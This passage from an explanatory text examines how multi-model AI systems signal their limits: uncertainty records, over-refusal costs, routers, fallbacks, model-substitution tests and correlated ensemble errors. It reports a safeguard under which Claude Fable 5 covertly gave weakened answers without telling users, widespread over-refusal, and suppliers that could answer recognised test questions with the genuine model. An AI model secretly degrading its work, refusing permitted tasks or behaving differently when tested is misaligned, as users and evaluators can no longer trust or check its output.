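The list is the easiest to check and explain. It suits handwriting, which the hospital already knows about and can recognise. A detector is most useful for new kinds of input, such as letters in a language that the reader has never processed. Developers can look for such gaps before real cases arrive. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones.

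A component that uses all three and declines whenever any of them gives a warning would miss the fewest limits, but their false alarms would add up. If confidence wrongly flags 3% of good letters, the detector 1% and the list 2%, staff could receive up to 6% of the good letters.

### Doubt that the text leaves out

A component may estimate its uncertainty well and still fail to pass it on. Suppose the text reader calculates a 55% chance that a doctor wrote "1.2 kg" and a 45% chance of "12 kg". If its output is plain text, it has to give one reading, so the language model receives "1.2 kg" with no sign that "12 kg" was almost as likely.

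Suppose the language model would give the letter a 5% chance of being urgent if the patient had lost 1.2 kg and a 90% chance if it was 12 kg. Given only the text, it puts the chance that "routine" is wrong at 5%, which is below Chow's 10% threshold, so it writes a routine note. With both readings, the chance is

$$0.55 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.90 \approx 0.43,$$

and the letter goes to staff. The language model applied the same rule both times, but in the first case it lacked the number that would have changed the result.

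The doubt therefore has to travel as data alongside the text, attached to the words it concerns:

```json
{
  "field": "weight_loss_kg",
  "readings": [
    {"value": 1.2, "probability": 0.55},
    {"value": 12, "probability": 0.45}
  ],
  "reason": "handwriting",
  "source": "page 1, line 7",
  "reader_version": "3.2"
}
```

The reason helps the next component choose a response, the source line lets a clerk check the scan, and the version identifies the reader whose probabilities the hospital has tested. The language model's output needs a similar record, or the component after it will receive no sign of the doubt.

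The calculation soon becomes too large when many words are doubtful. Ten words with two possible readings each have 1,024 combinations. The software can instead sample, say, 50 combinations according to their probabilities, run the language model on each, and count how often the priority changes. If one smudge covers several words, the software should not treat them as independent, because one mistake about the smudge could make them all wrong.

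Hedging in an answer is a poor substitute for such a record. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer, a program that used only the strength of the hedging would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When questions left out what they referred to, models stated their assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of attempted answers.

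A component's output may leave out some of its doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their working than in their final answers. Passing on the working would recover some of that doubt, but when the researchers included the working in their assessment, more answerable questions were marked as declined. Some models had learned to question themselves at length even when they were right.

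### The cost of declining too often

A component can avoid every error by declining every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, so a model that knows little can do very well by nearly always declining. Any such figure has to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model attempts.

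Strong models can also over-refuse, declining cases they could have handled. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest selective risk in the Arctic test, but it declined 63% of the questions whose options included a right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that older models rarely declined answerable questions. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wilcox and colleagues listed abstaining as an option for every question in the Arctic test.

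In a chain of components, refusals accumulate as errors do. If each of four components declines 5% of the cases that reach it, about 18.5% of cases never get through. A designer who sets each threshold separately may not notice this.

The penalty for declining also depends on how many cases the system has already declined. At the 10% threshold, the text reader sends staff 150 letters a day, 60 handwritten and 90 on faint faxes. If staff can read only 100, the other 50 have to wait. If the delay raises the penalty for declining one of those from 1 unit to 4, Chow's threshold for them rises to 40%, and the text reader should answer 50 of the faint faxes despite its 20% chance of misreading each one. It will get about 10 wrong, for a total penalty of 100 units, compared with 200 for leaving all 50 until the next day. Those 50 notes should carry a warning that the scan was faint.

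Refusals can also affect mainly one group. In this example, the reader gives an answer for 85% of letters overall but for none of the handwritten ones, so patients whose doctors write by hand always have to wait for staff.

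## Routers and fallbacks that report which model answered

If one component declines a letter and another model can handle it, the letter does not have to wait for staff. Developers therefore often run several models together, with a router that chooses among them or a fallback that takes over when one declines. The booking office still receives a single note, and unless that note includes the name of the model that wrote it, the office cannot tell when a weaker model has taken over.

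### Choosing a model before or after the first answer

A router chooses a model from the request alone. Suppose a large model would get a request right with probability $p_L$ and a small model with probability $p_S$, and that they cost $c_L$ and $c_S$ to run. If a wrong answer costs $C_e$, as in Chow's rule, the large model is worth using when

$$(p_L - p_S)\,C_e > c_L - c_S.$$

A router should choose between the small model and the large one based only on the difference between their probabilities of answering correctly. A request that both would probably get wrong should therefore go to the small model, or to a person. The router has to estimate both probabilities before either model has tried to answer.

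A cascade runs the small model first, scores its answer, and calls the large model only if the score is below a threshold. The score can depend on the content of the answer, such as whether the note mentions a symptom that isn't in the letter.

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per letter and the large one 20. Of the 1,000 daily letters, the small model's notes score well on 700, and the other 300 go to the large model. The cascade costs 1,000 + 300 × 20 = 7,000 units, compared with 20,000 for using the large model on everything. A router that made the same split would cost 6,700 units because each letter would go through only one model, but it would have to pick out the hard letters in advance.

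| | Notes | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the small model | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Written by the large model | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All notes | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |

If the large model would have got 7 of the 700 easier letters wrong, using it for every letter would have produced 37 wrong notes. The cascade therefore costs 65% less but produces 7 more wrong notes.

The better model's notes are wrong five times as often, because it receives only the hard letters. A clerk who sees "written by the large model" might check that note less carefully, even though the large model's notes most need checking. The model's name is useful to the clerk only if it comes with the model's error rate on the letters it receives.

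### How much routers save

In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou described an influential cascade, a system that tries models in order until an answer scores above a threshold. They trained a small model to score the answers, then searched for the order and thresholds that gave the best accuracy within a budget. They reported matching GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98% lower cost, or beating it by 4% at the same cost. A cascade can beat its best model because cheaper models get some questions right that the best one gets wrong.

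*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on people's votes between two chatbots' answers. The router estimates the chance that people would prefer the stronger model's answer and uses that model if the chance is above a threshold. The developers reported keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85% on a set of conversations. The saving was 45% on the MMLU exam and 35% on school maths problems, so the saving depends heavily on the requests.

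Newer results are less favorable to routers. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods on more than 400,000 results from 33 models and 21 datasets. The models complemented one another, as routing requires, but many of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell well short of a perfect router, mostly because they failed to pick a model that could answer when one was available.

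These studies measure accuracy and cost, but not whether users can tell which model answered. A product can do well on both measures without giving users that information.

### The GPT-5 router

The best-known router is the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it would keep training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered their remaining queries.

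The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been out of service for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Users saw the name GPT-5 throughout, so they could not tell a broken router from a disappointing model. Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering, and within days OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

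In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a model they had not chosen. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, replied that each switch applied to a single message. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though users who did not suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, in an update dated 11 December 2025. Their questions now went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short secondary summary, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred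 speed to better answers. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

The change made routing more predictable for free users, who could still select a reasoning model themselves. But they now had to judge when a question was too hard for the fast model, which is difficult when a wrong answer reads fluently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

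### Claude Fable 5's open and hidden safeguards

A system may also change models because the first one is not allowed to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. When separate AI systems called classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (here, extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would tell users every time this happened, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

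Anthropic made these classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner, and at first most biology and chemistry requests triggered the fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade the day after launch. The same question soon received a normal answer.

Fable 5 had another safeguard, for requests about developing the most capable ("frontier") language models. Anthropic's examples were building systems that prepare training data, infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialised chips. The launch post's list of new safeguards omitted this one, but the system card described it, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the passage the next day. According to the passage, the safeguard would "not be visible to the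 user", and Fable 5 would give a worse answer rather than switch to another model.

Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity (a steering vector), or applying a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

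Researchers and developers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal to developers who call the model from their own programs.

| Safeguard | What happened to a flagged request | What the user was told |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answered | Notice of the change of model |
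| Frontier model development, at launch | Fable 5 answered with reduced ability | Nothing |
| Frontier model development, revised | Opus 4.8 answered | Notice of the change of model |

The table describes Anthropic's own apps. Some press reports treated the first two rows as one. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model" and that the documentation did not disclose this. But rerouting was part of the open safeguards, and Anthropic disclosed the hidden one on page 13 of the system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguishes the two.

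The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes only the open fallback in its chapter on safeguards, so a reader of that chapter alone would not learn that one of the safeguards was once hidden. A changelog records the replacement, and a later chapter mentions that the initial safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

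### The argument over hidden safeguards

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable protections, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the restriction. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to probing, while a hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

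Critics thought the secrecy damaged research and trust. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", as Understanding AI reports. Others feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow frontier AI development, it should have stopped using its best model for that work while letting everyone else use it.

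Some critics objected to the restriction rather than the secrecy, and a visible notice does not resolve that objection. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict frontier development. He also argues that without strict safeguards, people would have had only Opus, not Fable.

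The small share of traffic understates the damage to research. Suppose the hidden safeguard affects 5% of one laboratory's requests. Fable 5 fails 10% of the laboratory's ordinary requests and 60% of the affected ones. The share of its failures that come from affected requests is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = 24\%.$$

The laboratory cannot separate those failures from the rest, so it cannot tell what the model can do. Laboratories that the safeguard never affects have the same doubt, because they cannot rule out that it has affected them.

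Hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes from users. The user who asked about protein could see the downgrade and report it, but someone who got a weakened answer by mistake would not have known there was anything to report. Anthropic may be right that there were very few false positives, but it published no false-positive rate that outsiders could check. Its 0.03% estimate covers all affected traffic, whether or not it was correctly flagged.

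The hidden safeguard's boundary was publicly stated in advance, but users could not tell from that statement whether any particular answer had been weakened. The limit was therefore not transparent, although stating a limit in advance is usually enough to make it so.

Anthropic has since narrowed the open safeguards. In August 2026, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept the bar on areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). With the current model, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who call the model from their own programs have to set up a fallback themselves.

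### What the program receives

Those developers use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for them, specifies what the API returns when a classifier declines a request. Suppose the referral service uses Fable 5 to write its notes, and a letter about a suspected viral infection wrongly triggers the biology classifier.

Without a fallback, the service receives a refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for success, although HTTP has a separate code, 403, for requests that a server refuses. A program therefore has to detect the refusal by checking whether the response's `stop_reason` field contains "refusal". The content is empty if the classifier acted before the model wrote anything. If it acted partway through, the developer should discard the partial text.

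Another field, `stop_details`, gives a category and an explanation. The categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for developing competing models, "reasoning_extraction" for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for everything else in Anthropic's usage policy. Both the category and the explanation can be empty, in which case the response doesn't indicate why the classifier declined. Anthropic therefore advises developers to detect a refusal from `stop_reason`, not from these two fields, and to use the explanation only as display text because its wording can change.

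Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger refusals in the cyber, biology, frontier-development and general categories. When a model refuses before producing any output, Anthropic charges for the request only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biology but not cyber, which suggests that wrongful refusals were a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology.

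With a fallback to Opus 4.8, the service receives a note and a record of the handover:

| Part of the response | Value for this letter | What it tells the service |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Opus 4.8 | Which model produced the answer |
| `fallback` block | From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, category "bio" | Where one model gave way to another, and why |
| Text | The priority note | The answer itself |
| `stop_reason` | "end_turn" | Opus 4.8 finished normally, so the refusal no longer appears here |
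| `usage.iterations` | Fable 5 with no text, then Opus 4.8 with the note | Every attempt, including the one that failed |

This unusually complete record shows that a limit was reached, what kind of limit it was and which model took over. But if the service's code copies only the text into the priority note, the clerk receives an ordinary note, and the service has masked a handover that the API reported.

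### Where the record has gaps

After a fallback, the API stores which model took over for about an hour. Later requests in the same conversation that have fallback switched on can go straight to that model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Because no model declines these later turns, they carry no `fallback` block. If Fable 5 declines the first of ten turns and Opus 4.8 answers all ten, a program that counts `fallback` blocks will count one fallback instead of ten. The other nine appear only in the `model` field and the list of attempts.

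The remembered choice can also affect harmless questions. A doctor whose first question triggered the biology classifier might next ask for help with a rota, and Opus 4.8 would answer that too.

By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback model. It does not publish the routing for each model, so a developer can find out which model answered only afterwards. A developer can instead name up to three fallback models from a list that Anthropic publishes. If the hospital has tested its service only on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, it should name Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

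The API can send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and the opening message names the model that started the answer. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway and Opus 4.8 finishes, a program that reads the model name only from the opening message will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

Fallback can also fail to happen:

- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal and may suggest a model to try directly.
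- If a tool makes its own call to Fable 5, the fallback setting of the main request does not apply to that call.
- If the developer sends requests in a batch, fallback is unavailable, and the results list a refused request as "succeeded", with the refusal recorded inside.

A hospital that monitors only error codes would miss all the refusals. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the counts diverge. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to using the model on Amazon's cloud, tells customers to treat refusals as a main path through their programs, because the model refuses significantly more often than earlier Claude models.

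Refusals can also distort test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates models, maintains a testing program called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task in Inspect typically scores zero by default, which looks the same as a real failure. Evaluators can count refusals as errors instead, or turn on fallback and have Inspect list each model change. Inspect also records the later turns that carry no block. The same guide states that the API does not give the refusal category once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's current documentation shows it in the block.

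Anthropic's own results show why evaluators need these records. Without them, Fable 5 would just look slightly worse at coding than Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the other trials went as well as Mythos 5's average, the trials with a fallback scored only about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's own 82.7%. Those tasks may have been harder, or switching models partway through may hurt performance.

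### The right model on the wrong server

A record can name the right model without showing that a request was handled incorrectly. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began accidentally sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the service that could take much longer inputs. This initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across servers, which increased the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025).

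Two other faults overlapped with this one. A wrong server setting corrupted some output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 in late August and early September. A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports contradicted one another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems.

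Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening its models. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but nobody outside the company could easily check this.

A rate of 0.8% is too low to show up in most averages but high enough for many people to notice. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 100 would have a $1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$ chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to stay on the same server, so fewer people were affected, but for longer.

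A `model` field would presumably have read "Sonnet 4" even for the misrouted requests, because they did reach Sonnet 4. The record would also have needed to include the server's type and settings to reveal the fault.

### Checking the model from outside

Every field in a record of which model answered is the supplier's own statement. Customers can test it by comparing the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer the same prompt differently, and the test has to compare the overall pattern of many answers.

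Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sample answers from the service and from the trusted copy, then calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ answers from the service, and $k$ a measure of how similar two texts are, the squared distance is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

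where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If both sources behave identically, the answers are as similar between sources as within each one, and the distance is zero.

For example, let $k$ be 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester sends the same referral letter to both systems many times. The trusted copy answers "soon" 70% of the time and "routine" 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two from the service with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The squared distance is $0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and check how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

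The best version of the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, with an average of 10 samples per prompt, so it typically detected a changed model about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's originals. Customers of those 11 services were getting something other than the model they had chosen by name, though this doesn't prove fraud, since a supplier may have compressed the model to cut costs or introduced a bug.

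Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If the supplier sends a random fraction $q$ of requests to another model, the squared distance is multiplied by $q^2$. With $q = 0.1$, the 0.08 above becomes 0.0008, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's misrouting in early August 2025, the tester would need more than 15,000 times as many, and at the 16% peak about 39 times as many. Such a test would have had a realistic chance of catching the fault only after it got worse.

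*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to detect when a supplier substitutes a different model. A supplier might use a compressed version of the model, mix two models at random, or recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model. Methods that use only the text of the answers struggled with subtle changes and with suppliers that adapt to the test. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word worked better, but many services do not reveal them.

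Testing a closed model is even harder, because customers have no trusted copy. They can compare the service's answers with those it gave last month, or with those of the same model from another supplier, but they can't be sure that either came from the original model. Ordinary test questions would not have revealed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, because it acted on only one kind of request. Outsiders would have needed to compare Fable 5 with an unrestricted copy, Mythos 5, which only Anthropic and a few partners had.

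Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can produce a signed statement of which program is running. A customer could check the signature without trusting the supplier. The statement would identify the software and the model's weights, but it could not show whether the router chose the right model for the request.

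## What agreement among several models does and does not show

A developer can send the same request to several models, called an ensemble, and combine their answers. This can cancel out some mistakes if the models err on different inputs. When a question has one right answer, disagreement also shows that at least one model is wrong. But if all the models make the same mistake, the user gets a wrong answer that several models seem to confirm.

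### Why disagreement is useful

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact account for ensembles that average numbers. Suppose the true value is $f$, member $i$ outputs $v_i$, and the ensemble outputs the weighted average $\bar v = \sum_i w_i v_i$, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Then

$$(\bar v - f)^2 = \sum_i w_i (v_i - f)^2 - \sum_i w_i (v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

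The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around the ensemble's output. This is the ambiguity decomposition, where "ambiguity" is the paper's word for the spread. We can prove it by writing $v_i - f$ as $(v_i - \bar v) + (\bar v - f)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from $\bar v$ sum to zero.

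Suppose three models estimate how many weeks a patient can safely wait, and the right answer is 6:

| Estimates | Ensemble's output | Members' average squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |

Software can calculate the spread without knowing the right answer. Since a squared error is never negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as the spread. The hospital would know from the estimates in the first row alone that this average is at least 6. A large spread can therefore mark a capability boundary, although the combined answer may still be good, as it is here. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a small spread does not guarantee accuracy. The models in the second row nearly agree, but their estimates are all far too high.

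The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The formula does not carry over to votes on labels such as "soon" and "urgent", and a vote can do worse than its members do on average. If two of three models choose the wrong label, the vote is wrong even though a third of its members are right. *Combining Predictors* shows that only one family of error measures allows this kind of decomposition.

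### Three readers with a shared blind spot

Suppose the hospital runs three text readers on every letter and takes the majority's reading. Each misreads 10% of letters, and for simplicity, readers that misread the same letter produce the same wrong text. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

and all three are wrong with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

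Now suppose that all three fail on the same 5% of letters, perhaps because none of them learned to read one style of handwriting. To keep each reader's total at 10%, let each also misread a share $r$ of the other letters independently, where $0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10$ and so $r \approx 0.053$. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$0.05 + 0.95\,\big(3r^2(1-r) + r^3\big) \approx 0.058.$$

| Per 1,000 letters | Independent errors | Shared cause |
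|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 730 | 858 |
| Majority is wrong | 28 | 58 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 1 | 50 |

If the hospital sent staff every letter on which the readers disagreed, it would prevent 27 of the 28 errors in the first case but only 7 or 8 of the 58 in the second. The readers with the shared blind spot also agree more often, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the ensemble that makes about twice as many errors.

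### Independently written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

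Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

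Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults tended to be subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

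Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. They tested it on one small problem. Some advocates of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Programs written in different languages,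 and by AI systems from different companies, shared faults.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios, and raised the share with no failures from 56% to 68%. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. The worst trio failed 419 times, probably because of the shared geometric mistake.

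### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The one from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on only the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

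| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | If models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for those similarities. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

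Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The questions came from MMLU, which includes some mislabelled questions, and two models that both answer one of these correctly would count as sharing a mistake. Label errors could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes, because better models answer such questions correctly more often. Neither problem easily explains why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

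In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Their errors relative to human ratings were correlated too. In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure errors alone.

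Shared errors also make one model less reliable at checking another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together, the panel is worth

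$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and $\bar\phi = 0.391$, this gives about 2.2. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

The panel of judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 sentence pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored 84.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

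Disagreement was still informative. When the nine judges split, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous. But that leaves a 9.1% error rate for unanimous votes, and Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these errors are disagreements with a narrow human majority. However, even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

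Other panels show similar overlap. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models amounted to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer $1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$ of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that the group collectively knows the answer.

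### What combining does to a dissenting answer

The result of a vote doesn't show how close it was unless the system also reports the count. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and then voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. Voting got 74.3% of all the questions right. A combiner that picked a correct answer whenever any model had one would have got 84.3%.

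Asking another language model to read the debates and overrule the vote made accuracy worse. He and colleagues did better with a set of decision trees that considered features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and offered new arguments. When the trees overruled a vote and the change mattered, they were right 81.2% of the time. The researchers tuned how readily the trees overruled votes to get the largest gain on each benchmark, so the method may do less well on new questions.

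Combining outputs can also hide an abstention. Suppose two of three text readers output "1.2 kg" and the third flags the weight as unreadable. A combiner that counts only readings will record a unanimous two votes for 1.2 kg and lose the warning. In Kohli's panel, software gave a pseudo-random label to any reply it could not interpret. This affected fewer than 0.1% of judgements and would hardly have changed the results, but in a live service the same rule would count a component's failure to answer as a vote.

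Discussion can remove dissent before the vote. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models it tested, some of these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. Recording each member's answer before the discussion would preserve evidence of the disagreement.

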